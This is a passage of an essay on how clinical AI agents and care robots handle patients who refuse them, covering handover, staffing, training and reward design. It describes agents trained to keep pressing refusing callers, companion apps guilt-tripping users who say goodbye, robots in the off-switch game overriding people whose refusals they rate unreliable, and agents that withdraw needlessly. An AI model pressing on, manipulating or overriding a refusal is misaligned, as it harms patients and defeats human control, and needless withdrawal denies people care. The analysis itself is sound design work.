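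Patients who refuse a machine usually still want the care, so there is often little to warn them about. A woman who wants a person to book her scan risks a few minutes on hold. But in Utah, Doctronic's AI is allowed to renew prescriptions for drugs including apixaban, a blood thinner that people with an irregular heartbeat take to prevent strokes. If a man with two tablets left turns down the AI on a Friday evening, he needs to know that a gap in treatment could be dangerous, and he needs a person to renew the prescription before he runs out.

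*Truman* put the duty to inform on the physician, and the judges had no reason in 1980 to consider whether software could perform it. It is safest for the clinician who recommended the care to explain any medical risk, and for an aide or receptionist to explain practical matters such as the wait. The machine can deliver one sentence written by a clinician and then bring in a person. Whoever speaks should record what they told the patient. Thomas, the physician in *Truman*, may well have recommended the test dozens of times, but his records didn't help him prove it.

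### Why the machine shouldn't argue its own case

Software could explain the risks of refusal more thoroughly than a busy nurse, and without tiring. But it might also be too good at changing people's minds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and had on average eight hours of paid preparation. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than these debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group.

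In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

The AI seems to have won by writing much more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

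None of these people were deciding about their own medical care, and they had all volunteered to chat with a stranger. A telephone agent also speaks at roughly human speed, which should remove much of the advantage. But the slowed-down AI still matched coached champion debaters, and few 84-year-olds with a broken hip could argue as well as they do.

The effects faded from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points in a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later. This fading matters a great deal in politics but very little in a care home, where persuasion has to last only until the resident is strapped into the lift. If a resident gives in and regrets it 15 minutes later, the lift has already happened.

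One reply is that a machine that says nothing leaves people uninformed. A woman might refuse AI reading of her mammogram because she mistakenly believes that no doctor will look at it, and if the machine said nothing, she could lose the benefit of that reading. *Truman* supports this reply, since Thomas's fault, if he had one, was saying too little.

A patient who refuses can learn what she needs to know without a debate. One neutral statement covers the main disadvantage of refusing and what she will get instead. A clinician writes it in advance, every patient who refuses hears the same wording, and it doesn't end by asking her to reconsider. If she has a question, the machine can give a short factual answer or pass the question to a person. The machine is persuading her if its wording is meant to change her answer, or if it adds a second reason because the first one didn't work.

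| Situation | One neutral statement | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a lifting robot | "Two aides will lift you instead. You may wait twenty minutes, and there is some risk of a fall." | "Most residents love it, and it saves the aides' backs." |
| Refusing a telephone agent | "The wait for a person is about four minutes." | "Our staff are very busy, and I can do this right now." |
| Refusing an AI prescription renewal | "A doctor will review this instead. You could run out before then, so please tell us how many tablets you have." | "Doctors agree with my recommendations 91% of the time." |

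A persuasive claim can be true. For example, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. A patient who asks how accurate the system is should get that figure, but it shouldn't be offered unasked to a patient who has just refused the system.

Staff can press too hard as well. When family doctors in the British weight-loss trial responded to a refusal with more information, they annoyed some patients and changed no minds. An aide who dislikes the robot shouldn't talk a resident out of using it either. A resident who wants the robot needs the same brief account of its risks, without a lecture about human contact.

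### Live transfer or a call-back

The agent can either keep the caller on the line until a person answers (a live transfer) or have someone phone her later (a call-back). A live transfer is better for anyone who is in pain, confused or hard to reach again. A call-back suits a routine request when the queue is long, provided the caller gets a definite time and keeps her place. It works badly for someone who shares a phone or never answers unknown numbers. Clinics have little published evidence comparing the two, so they should track how many promised calls reach the patient.

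In two Utah prescription pilots, companies promise patients human review on request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets patients ask for a physician's review at any point and requires the app to present this option clearly throughout. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) calls it a "persistent option". In the second pilot, Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, uses AI to renew medicines such as antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a simple request for human review there leads to immediate escalation.

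"Immediate" may describe only how quickly the AI passes the case on. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent reviews should reach a provider's queue within 24 business hours. If a business day has eight hours, that is three working days, so a case escalated at closing time on Friday could reach the queue on Wednesday evening and still meet the target. The state may have meant a single day, but patients need an unambiguous deadline, and it should cover the time until a person answers.

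It isn't yet clear how often patients make such requests. Doctronic's agreement calls for measuring this in the pilot's second phase, and the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began. The early results in Fierce Healthcare are about the AI's decisions. The AI declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of its clinical escalations overly cautious.

*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports that fewer than 3% of patients refused to engage with a telephone agent that booked appointments for WellSpan, an American health system. Before WellSpan introduced the agent, its call centers covered only half of its primary care practices and patients faced long waits, so some may have accepted the agent because they expected to wait for a person. The same paper describes calls to 11,000 women with normal mammograms. The agent reached 5,019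 of them, and 2,734 finished the conversation. The other 2,285 may have been busy, suspicious or unwilling to talk to software. Whatever the reason, they still need their results, so a letter or a person should follow every unfinished call.

People may also drop out of repeated calls without refusing. In *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, a randomized trial, 75.6% of participants completed the first contact and 47.4% the seventh, although surveys had replaced many of the calls by then. In interviews for *Patient Perspectives on Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Atrial Fibrillation Self-Management*, some patients said the calls felt like talking to a friend. Others felt restricted by the preset answers and sometimes had to choose one that was wrong for them. Patients should be able to answer any question with "I'd rather tell a person."

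Agents can also hand over too readily. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test with simulated customers outside health care, voice agents transferred 7.6% of angry callers and 4.1% of calm ones to humans, although no caller asked for this and the agents were supposed to be able to complete every task. A patient who prefers software may not want to be sent to a queue. But the agents completed only 29.1% of the calls, so some of the transferred callers were probably better off with a person. The agent could let callers decide whether to be transferred.

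### What passes to the person, and what to delete

The person who takes over needs the patient's name, how to reach her, what she wanted, what the machine has already done and anything urgent she mentioned. They also need to know that she refused the machine, in her own words if possible, and whether she needs an interpreter or has trouble hearing. They don't need the software's estimate of her mood, since a label such as "uncooperative" could make a nurse wary of a patient who only asked to speak to a person.

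For a lifting robot, the handover happens at the bedside. The aide should hear which part of the lift upset the resident, whether she cried out in pain, and whether the straps are still under her.

Deletion is harder, because some of what the machine collected may be medically important. If a caller mentions chest pain and then refuses the agent, the chest pain belongs in her record. If a patient stops an AI scribe ten minutes into a visit, the doctor can write the note from memory and delete the audio and draft, unless the patient wants them kept or the law requires keeping them. The service should keep a short log of each refusal, including when it happened and how long the machine took to stop. Without that log, a patient couldn't prove that the machine kept going after she refused.

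Two of the Utah agreements limit what companies may do with such data. Doctronic may keep only what is clinically necessary for continuity of care and quality assurance. Quality assurance is broad enough to include a conversation the patient wanted to end. In the acne pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from selling or transferring user data to third parties, with exceptions for the company's technical providers, pharmacies and treating clinicians, state oversight, legal demands, and anyone the patient explicitly chooses. Auditors may see individual data only after Nolla has removed identifying details. A service could also prohibit anyone from using a refused session to train or market the product unless the patient agrees.

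The clinic should also follow up on what happens after the transfer. *Effectiveness of conversational script optimization by intelligent consultation robots* describes a vaccination clinic's telephone robot that couldn't record calls once they had passed to staff, so the clinic could count its transfers but couldn't use recordings to learn whether those callers got help. About 12% of callers hung up as soon as the robot answered. Some were probably nuisance callers, and others may have been refusing the robot.

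### How many people it takes

Suppose that 12 callers an hour ask for a person and each conversation takes 5 minutes. That makes 60 minutes of work an hour, but one worker isn't enough because callers arrive at uneven intervals. The worker can't use a quiet ten minutes to get through calls that haven't come in yet, so the backlog tends to grow.

The usual queueing model assumes that callers arrive at random, that conversations vary in length around the average, and that nobody hangs up. The average wait is then

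average wait = P / (cμ − λ),

where P is the chance that a caller has to wait at all, c is the number of workers, μ is the number of conversations each can finish in an hour, and λ is the number of requests an hour. With two workers, P is 1/3, and together they can finish 24 conversations an hour, 12 more than they receive. The average wait is 1/3 ÷ 12 = 1/36 of an hour, or 100 seconds. With three workers, P is 1/11 and the average wait is about 14 seconds.

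| Workers | Share of their time spent on calls | Callers who have to wait | Average wait, all callers | Average wait, those who wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Nearly all, eventually | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 100 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 33% | 9% | 14 seconds | 2.5 minutes |

The average wait is 100 seconds, but most callers don't wait at all and a third wait five minutes on average. Two workers spend half their time off the phone, which a manager may see as waste. They can use that time for paperwork, but only if they can drop it when the phone rings.

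The wait for a person depends heavily on how long each call lasts. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) estimates that a receptionist's calls average three minutes and labor costs $15 an hour. At that call length, one worker could handle the 12 requests an hour with an average wait of 4.5 minutes, and two would cut the wait to about 18 seconds. Callers who have refused a machine may take longer because they have to explain the problem and perhaps complain first. At the same wage, two workers would cost $2.50 per request, compared with the paper's estimate of $0.75 for a receptionist who is always busy.

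A small clinic may never get 12 requests an hour. If a clinic received 450 calls in an eight-hour day and 3% of callers refused the agent, it would get about 14 requests a day, and one available worker could answer them with an average wait of under a minute. If 20% refused, it would get 90 a day, or more than 11 an hour, which would be too many for one worker. The clinic can't know in advance how many callers will refuse, so it should start with more staff than it expects to need.

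### When nobody is available

Before a machine starts a task, it should check that a person can take over. With a lifting robot, it is too late to find out that no one is available once the resident is in the air. If the only aide on the corridor is busy, the robot should stay where it is, and the resident should be told why.

If a patient refuses when no staff are free, what happens next depends on whether the task can wait. A patient who refuses to use software to book a routine scan at 2 a.m. can get a call from staff in the morning. A caller with chest pain should go straight to the emergency services without having to answer the agent's questions first.

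A man who refuses a robot's help to the toilet at 3 a.m. can't wait until morning for an aide. Staff should tell him truthfully how long an aide will take and offer something he can use in the meantime, such as a urinal bottle. He may then decide he prefers the robot to a twenty-minute wait, and that is his choice to make. Staff should record it as an acceptance during a shortage, though, because it is weak evidence of what he would choose if an aide were free. If most of a home's acceptances are of this kind, its residents have no real alternative to the robot.

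Refusers can also end up with slower or worse care during the day. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* describes a practice that had more than 500 unresolved messages at its worst and resolved fewer than half of requests on the same day. After it introduced an AI platform in March 2026, the backlog fell below 10 and the practice resolved more than 90% of requests on the same day. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, but it suggests the delays a patient might face if she refuses the AI and the practice has cut too many staff. If the practice keeps enough staff and the software handles most of the calls, the staff should be able to answer hers faster than before.

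A phone line staffed by people may also serve some patients worse than others. For *A qualitative mystery shopper study*, researchers posing as new patients phoned American primary care offices. They got appointments in 31 of 66 calls in English but only 18 of 63 in Spanish. Some failures were wrong numbers or specialist offices, so the rates don't measure staff behavior alone. Still, a Spanish speaker who refuses an AI agent fluent in Spanish may lose more than an English speaker would, and the clinic should have someone who can talk with her in Spanish.

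A higher price can penalize refusal too. Doctronic charged $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit with a physician. In its proposal to the state, the company promised people who prefer human judgment access to traditional care "without barriers". To keep that promise, it should charge a patient who asks for a physician's review no more than $4. Patients who fail the identity or prescription check, such as an older man whose name is misspelled on his pill bottle, get an email address for technical support. They haven't refused anything, but they need a person just as much as patients who have.

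### Recording the answer and leaving it alone

A useful note is specific. It might record that on December 3 Mrs. Alvarez refused the lifting robot because she was frightened when her feet left the bed, that she is happy with the telephone agent, and that staff should ask again about the robot if she brings it up or once her hip has healed. If the note recorded only "refuses technology," she would also lose the agent she likes. The refusal has to be entered in the machines' schedules as well as passed on to staff. If the robot's schedule still lists her for 7:30, an aide who is new that morning will probably follow it.

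Repeated offers can produce a "yes" that means very little. Suppose a care home asks a resident before each of her four daily transfers whether she will accept a robot's help, and each time there is a 95% chance that she says no. If her answers are independent, the chance that she says "yes" at least once in a week of 28 offers is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%.

Staff need a reason to ask a resident again after she has refused a robot. She may bring it up herself, her health may change, or the home may get a machine without the feature that frightened her. If none of these happens, asking once or twice a year is probably enough. Some residents, especially those with dementia, want the robot on some mornings and not on others, so staff should keep asking them each day.

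An earlier "yes" carries less weight than an earlier refusal, because staff still have to stop if the resident later pushes the robot away. But if a resident prefers the robot, staff should record that too, so she doesn't have to defend her choice to every new aide who offers to lift her by hand.

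## Training a system to withdraw

An engineer can wire a lifting robot's stop button to work every time, but nobody can list in advance every way a caller might refuse a telephone agent. An agent built on a language model, the kind of AI that generates text, has to learn to handle refusals in training. Its developers should first write down the behavior they want. One version, condensed from the seven-step procedure, is:

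When a patient refuses the machine, in words or behavior, it stops the task as soon as she is safe. It gives her one neutral statement of the possible consequences of refusing, offers her care from a person, and tells that person what they need to know. It doesn't argue, and it doesn't ask again without a new reason. If it is unclear whether she has refused, the machine pauses and asks once. If she hasn't refused, it carries on.

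The last sentence protects patients who want the machine. Without it, an agent that handed over every caller would follow the rule perfectly.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

A clinic can build its agent on a general-purpose model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. Each company publishes a document describing how it wants its models to behave, and parts of both documents support the rule.

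Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Claude should usually follow operators, the businesses that build products on it, when their instructions conflict with what a user wants. But some defaults apply whatever the operator wants. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, "so they can seek assistance elsewhere". It should also refer them to emergency services if a life is at risk, never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and not manipulate users against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency.

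Suppose a clinic instructs its agent never to transfer callers who want routine bookings, and a woman asks for a person to book her scan. Under these defaults, the agent should at least tell her that it can't transfer her, so she can hang up and try another number. This is more honest than pretending not to understand, but she still hasn't reached a person. Anthropic also tells Claude not to follow instructions that keep users from help they urgently need, which would cover a caller with chest pain but not this one. To give callers like her a right to a transfer, the clinic has to include it in its own instructions.

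OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. It names five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A passage especially relevant to refusals, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), states that GPT may point out consequences a user has overlooked, but should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". By this standard, a robot does not have a resident's agreement to be lifted just because its software predicts that she will be glad of it once she is in her chair.

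The same passage encourages the model to help users reflect, for example before they send an angry email. That is reasonable for email, but an agent could treat it as permission to keep raising overlooked consequences with a patient who has already said no. A clinic would have to add the stricter limit of one neutral statement.

An earlier Model Spec, from October 2025, contained a rule much like the one a care service needs. OpenAI (2025) told its models to stay within a scope of action agreed with the user or developer, even if going further seemed to be in the user's best interest. If a model delegated part of a task to other software, that software had to respect requests to stop work. But OpenAI ranked instructions from developers, the businesses that build on its models, above those from users, and Mowshowitz considers this ranking fundamentally unchanged in the new version. A clinic's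 instruction to keep trying could therefore outrank a caller's request to speak to a person, unless one of OpenAI's own higher-ranking rules prevented it.

Both documents are mainly about users and the businesses that serve them, and a patient may be neither. The user of an AI scribe is the doctor, and the user of a lifting robot may be the aide who starts it. If the doctor wants the recording and the patient doesn't, a model that faithfully served its user would keep recording. The rule above therefore refers to the patient, regardless of who operates the machine.

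These documents describe intended behavior, and models can fall short of it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Even if the underlying model came with a good document, a clinic can't assume that its agent will withdraw properly.

### How training changes a model

A language model writes a reply piece by piece, calculating a probability for every possible next piece at each step. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to make some replies more likely.

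To fine-tune a model on examples, developers give it the start of a conversation and the reply they want. The usual measure of error is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the desired reply. If a caller asks for a person and the model assigns "I'll get someone for you" a probability of 20%, the error is 1.61. Raising the probability to 90% cuts the error to 0.11. After thousands of varied examples, the model should also respond well to wording that wasn't in them. But if every refusal in the examples contains the word "person", the model may learn to react to that word and miss callers who ask for a nurse.

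Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, needs no sample replies. The model produces its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, another AI model, or a program that checks whether the call ended with a booking. This method suits long calls, in which many replies could be acceptable. But the model learns whatever raises the score, even if the developers didn't intend it.

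Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also trains Claude by having it critique and revise its own answers according to written principles. A developer could do the same with the withdrawal rule. The model might draft "I can help you with that!" in response to a caller who wants a person, compare the draft with the rule, and replace it with an offer to transfer her. This is cheap and needs few human graders. But a model that misses a likely refusal, such as "my daughter usually does this for me," when drafting an answer will probably miss it again when checking. Developers therefore need human-labeled examples of indirect refusals.

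### Collecting refusals, and things that only look like refusals

A clinic's own calls will supply few of these examples. If 3% of callers refuse the agent and 2% speak Tamil, the clinic would need about 830,000 calls to collect 500 refusals in Tamil. Translated English refusals are a poor substitute, because speakers of different languages soften refusals differently.

Refusals are the recordings a service has least right to use. A patient who has just told an agent to go away is unlikely to want the company to train on her voice. A staff member could ask her permission later, but patients who agree may be less strongly opposed to AI than those who don't. Developers will have to pay participants to act out many of the refusals. These participants should include people with slurred speech, people who use speech-generating devices, and people with aphasia, a language impairment after brain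 damage that can make someone say "yes" when they mean "no". Acted refusals are probably clearer than real ones because participants needn't worry about offending the clinic, so developers still need some genuine calls in the training set.

The patient who gave a signal is usually the best person to label it. Staff should ask "Did you want the machine to stop?" separately from "Are you glad it carried on?" A woman who wanted the robot to stop but was pleased to reach her chair would answer yes to both. If the developers used only her second answer, they would teach the robot that her refusal didn't count.

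When residents can't answer, people who know them well have to label the recordings. These people may disagree, and some have an interest in the result. An aide who still has six residents to get out of bed may see a stiff arm as nothing unusual. It would help if several people, including someone who doesn't work for the home, labeled each recording without seeing each other's answers. If three of four think the resident was refusing, the training target can be 75%, which gives the model more information than a plain "yes".

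The training set also needs near-misses, signals that resemble a refusal but aren't one. They work best when each is paired with a real refusal, because the model then has to learn what separates the two. *XSTest*, published by Paul Röttger and colleagues in 2023, uses a similar method to test whether chatbots turn down harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

| A refusal | A near-miss | What separates them |
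|---|---|---|
| "No", when the agent offers to continue | "No", when it asks whether she has allergies | The question she is answering |
| "I want a person to do this" | "I want a person with me for the scan" | What she wants the person for |
| "Stop", as the sling tightens | "Stop there, that's perfect" | The rest of the sentence; the robot should halt either way, but withdraw only after the refusal |
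| Silence from a caller who usually answers at once | The same silence from a man whose Parkinson's disease always delays his answers | Each caller's usual pace |
| "I hate these machines, get me a nurse" | "I hate these machines, but go on" | Whether she lets it continue |

The last near-miss is a grudging acceptance. The agent may carry on, but the service should record the caller's reluctance, because many such answers would suggest that callers don't think they have a real alternative.

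### Why a reward for finished calls teaches an agent to press on

Suppose developers give the agent 1 point for each completed call and 0 for each handover. Suppose also that when callers refuse and the agent presses on, 30% of them give in and complete the call. Pressing on then earns 0.3 points on average and handing over earns 0, so training will favor pressing on. A manager who wants the agent to book as many scans as possible could easily choose this reward without intending that result.

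Fine-tuning can cause the same problem if developers choose their examples by outcome. If the agent presses on with 100 patients who refuse and 30 of them give in, the records will list those 30 calls as successful. A developer who trains the next version on all successful calls will then include 30 examples of wearing a patient down.

A penalty can correct the incentive only if graders notice the behavior. If they catch one case in ten and each costs the agent F points, pressing on is worth

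0.3 − 0.1F,

which is negative only if F is greater than 3. If graders caught every case, any penalty above 0.3 would be enough.

Even a penalty of 4 would have less effect than it seems, because an agent is rarely certain that a caller has refused. Let p be the probability that she has, and suppose that 90% of willing callers complete the call. The expected reward for carrying on is then 0.9(1 − p) + p(0.3 − 0.4) = 0.9 − p, where the first term covers the chance that she is willing and the second the chance that she isn't. The agent would therefore earn more by carrying on until it was 90% sure she had refused. Lowering this threshold to 50% would take a penalty of 12.

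If the penalty for missing a refusal is very large and graders mistakenly apply it to a few calls with willing patients, the agent will learn to avoid anyone who sounds slightly hesitant. Catching more of the missed refusals works better than relying on a very large penalty. In calls with volunteers who follow a script, the developers know which callers are refusing, so they can catch every missed refusal and use a modest penalty. The agent might still learn to recognize the scripted calls and behave differently in real ones, so the scripts need to vary, and graders should also review a sample of real calls.

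Benchmarks can strengthen the incentive to press on, because developers tune models to do well on them. In tau-bench, a 2024 test from the company Sierra, AI agents serve simulated customers of an online shop and an airline. The test's written policy requires the agent to transfer a customer to a human if, and only if, the agent can't handle the request itself. The description of the transfer tool also allows a transfer when a customer explicitly asks for a human. An agent following only the policy would have to keep a customer who wanted a person but needed only an ordinary refund. A clinic that buys a customer-service agent with a high score should check which rule the agent follows.

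### Companion apps that pressure people to stay

Many companion apps earn more money the longer people use them, so they are a good place to look for systems that resist a user's leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six widely used apps. They had an OpenAI model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the chatbot, and then say goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app responded with one of six kinds of emotional pressure. Some messages induced guilt ("You're leaving already?"), while others raised curiosity by offering, for example, to show a selfie.

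In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies to a goodbye increased engagement afterward by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry at the attempt to keep them, not because they were enjoying themselves. Training a system to maximize messages would reward it even when those messages were angry protests.

The same tactics also made people more likely to want to quit the app and to criticize it to others, and needy or coercive messages had the worst effects. A company that measured only conversation length would record a gain without detecting these harms.

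The audit tested finished products, so it can't show whether developers wrote these replies deliberately, rewards encouraged them, or the models picked them up from human writing. It didn't involve patients, but a lonely care-home resident may find it harder than a survey participant would to leave a chatbot that pleads with her. Anthropic rules out exploiting users' emotions against their interests, which would cover many of these replies. A care home that buys a companion robot could ask the supplier whether training rewarded longer conversations. Developers can remove that incentive by giving no reward for anything that happens after a goodbye.

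De Freitas and colleagues also found that most people leave without saying goodbye. Of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, 23.2% contained at least one of 60 common farewell expressions, as did 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. A training set that contained only explicit goodbyes would leave out most departures. The agent also has to learn how to respond when a caller hangs up without saying goodbye, and it shouldn't phone her back immediately.

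### The off-switch game

The agent described so far withdraws only because of the rewards and penalties attached to withdrawing. Another approach gives the agent the goal of benefiting the person but makes it uncertain about what would benefit her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this idea. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

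Suppose the robot's action is to lift a resident into her chair. There is an 80% chance that the lift would do her good, worth +10, and a 20% chance that it would harm her, worth −20. Lifting her without waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If the robot waits and she always judges correctly, she will allow the good lifts and stop the harmful ones, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot does better by deferring to her because she has information it lacks, perhaps that her hip hurts this morning. With a person who never errs, deferring can't be worse than acting, whatever the probabilities and payoffs are.

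People do make mistakes, however. If she errs at rate e, she stops a fraction e of the good lifts and allows a fraction e of the harmful ones. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e.

This equals 4 when e is one third. If the robot's software estimates that she is wrong more often than that, the robot will earn more by ignoring her.

The threshold also falls as the robot becomes more confident, as the table shows for the same gains and losses.

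| Robot's confidence that the lift is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Error rate above which the robot overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot with an excellent safety record would therefore override almost anyone. Its confidence might also be mistaken, for example if the manufacturer had tested it only on people without hip fractures.

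### What this means for patients whom others consider confused

In a hypothetical case, two residents say "no" to the same lift. The robot starts with 80% confidence that the lift is good. Its software estimates one woman's error rate at 10%, so her "no" cuts this confidence to about 31%. Going ahead would be worth about −11, so the robot stops. Her neighbor has a diagnosis of dementia, and the software estimates her error rate at 40%. Her "no" cuts the confidence only to about 73%. Going ahead is still worth about +1.8, so the robot lifts her.

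The neighbor loses her say because of a label, but capacity depends on the decision and the moment, and she may fully understand that she doesn't want to be in the sling. People with speech impairments are at risk too. If a robot often mishears a man with slurred speech, its records will make his answers look unreliable, even though the fault is in the microphone or the software.

The estimate can also become circular. The simplest way for the software to calculate how often a resident errs is to count how often she disagrees with its prediction of what is good for her. Each refusal then makes her seem less reliable, and after enough refusals the robot no longer withdraws when she tells it to, so the patients who object most often would have the least protection.

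Adding the harm of being lifted against one's will to the calculation as a finite penalty does not always prevent an override, since a large enough expected benefit will outweigh it. If the penalty is 5, overriding the neighbor becomes a bad choice, because 1.8 − 5 is negative. But if the robot starts with 99% confidence, lifting her after her refusal is worth about 9.6, or 4.6 after subtracting the penalty.

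### Refusal as evidence and refusal as a limit

The off-switch game treats a refusal as evidence about whether the action will benefit the person, while the withdrawal rule treats it as a limit on what the machine may do. Once a patient has refused, the machine may not continue, however large the predicted benefit, so it doesn't need to estimate her error rate.

If the machine defers to refusals, some patients will stay in bed on mornings when they would have been better off in a chair. For a woman who errs 40% of the time, deferring is worth 8 − 12 × 0.4 = 3.2, compared with 4 for always lifting her, so she loses 0.8 per lift on average. But the law lets adults with capacity refuse treatment even when they stand to lose much more, as Ms B did when she refused the ventilator that kept her alive. If a patient may lack capacity, the machine should stop while a person assesses her and decides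 what the law allows.

Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgment in Claude over giving it strict rules. *Claude's Constitution* says clear rules make most sense when errors are so serious that behavior must be predictable and easy to check, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the system. A lifting robot fits all three cases well, which supports giving it a fixed limit. A mistake means force on a frail person's body, the robot's judgment about her is uncertain, and a manager short of aides has a reason to adjust the estimates.

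When a signal is unclear, the machine has to estimate the probability that it was a refusal, and the expected benefit of lifting the patient should not influence that estimate. Refusals are also evidence about the machine. If 12 of 40 residents refuse the same sling, the manufacturer should examine the sling before anyone attributes the refusals to confusion.

Training makes withdrawal more likely but can't guarantee it. A separate, simpler program should therefore block the learned system from continuing after the clearest refusals, such as the word "stop" or a press of the stop button. The learned system can then handle the hesitant and indirect refusals that a simple program would miss.

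### Teaching the system not to withdraw too easily

Askell and Carlsmith warn that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Their example is a model trained always to recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this doesn't serve the person. They worry that it would learn a broader lesson, that protecting itself matters more than meeting the person's needs. This is the company's current understanding, and the document gives no figures to support it, but a similar effect is plausible here. An agent trained to transfer callers at the first sign of difficulty might learn to get rid of difficult callers, including a slow speaker who is happy with the agent.

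Needless withdrawals also take up staff time that patients who refuse the agent need. In the earlier example of a clinic with 450 calls a day, about 14 callers refuse the agent. If the agent also transfers 5% of the willing callers to staff, that adds about 22 more to the queue, so most of the callers in it had not refused the agent.

The reward therefore has to count both mistakes. A simple version assumes that developers know whether each caller has refused and that she answers clearly when asked:

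| | Carry on | Ask once | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Caller is willing** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Caller has refused** | −1 | 0.9 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the caller has refused, the agent earns an average of 1 − 2p points by carrying on, 0.9 by asking and p by handing over. It does best by carrying on when p is below 5%, asking when p is between 5% and 90%, and handing over when p is above 90%. The 5% threshold matches the one calculated earlier for pausing a robot, because here too failing to ask someone who has refused loses 19 times as many points as asking someone who is willing (1.9 against 0.1). An agent that handed over every caller would average only 0.03 points if 3% of callers refused.

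An agent that ignored every refusal would still average a reward of 0.94, compared with 1 for a perfect agent. Because the difference is so small, training on an ordinary mix of calls may never teach the agent to notice refusals. Developers can include many more refusals, perhaps making them half of the training calls, but the agent may then expect refusals too often. Suppose a flat "okay" is 1.5 times as common among refusers as among willing callers. In real calls, it raises the chance of a refusal only from 3% to 4.4%, so the agent should carry on. An agent that had learned to expect refusals in half of all calls would put the chance at 60% and interrupt to ask. Developers can correct this by finishing the training on a realistic mix of calls or by adjusting the agent's estimates afterwards.

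Medical benchmarks already score some referrals to people, but they judge those referrals by medical need. OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, uses criteria written by 262 physicians to score replies in 5,000 health conversations. Emergency referral is one of its themes, so a model should send someone with signs of a stroke to a hospital and avoid alarming someone with a harmless rash. But the patient with the rash may still want a person because she doesn't want to discuss her body with software. A benchmark for withdrawal would need many cases like hers, in which the software could do the task well but the patient doesn't want it to, along with matching cases in which she is content to continue.

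This research doesn't show that such training works, because none of the groups trained a system to withdraw from patients who refused it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyzed a mathematical game, De Freitas and colleagues audited finished apps and ran experiments on their tactics, and Anthropic and OpenAI published their intentions. A direct experiment could train one of two identical telephone agents on labeled refusals and near-misses, then have both take calls from the same volunteers. The researchers would compare missed refusals and needless withdrawals separately for each language and impairment, because an agent could have a good average and still ignore most refusals in Tamil.

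## Testing and auditing withdrawal

A developer can train a telephone agent on thousands of refusals and still not know how many it will miss when real patients call. The clinic that buys the agent knows even less, because a missed refusal looks like a success in most records. If a woman asks to speak to a person and the agent books her scan anyway, the system records a booking. Someone has to test for missed refusals, first with volunteers who refuse on purpose and later among real patients.

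### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed-refusal rate** | Refusals after which the machine carried on, divided by all refusals | Dividing by all contacts, which turns 80 misses in 1,600 refusals (5%) into 0.2% of 40,000 calls |
| **Needless-withdrawal rate** | Willing patients whose task the machine ended, divided by all willing patients | Counting a two-second pause as a withdrawal |
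| **Time to stop** | From the first sign of refusal until the machine has stopped and the patient is safe | Starting the clock when the software detects the refusal |
| **Time to reach a person** | From the refusal until a person speaks to the patient | Leaving out patients who gave up |
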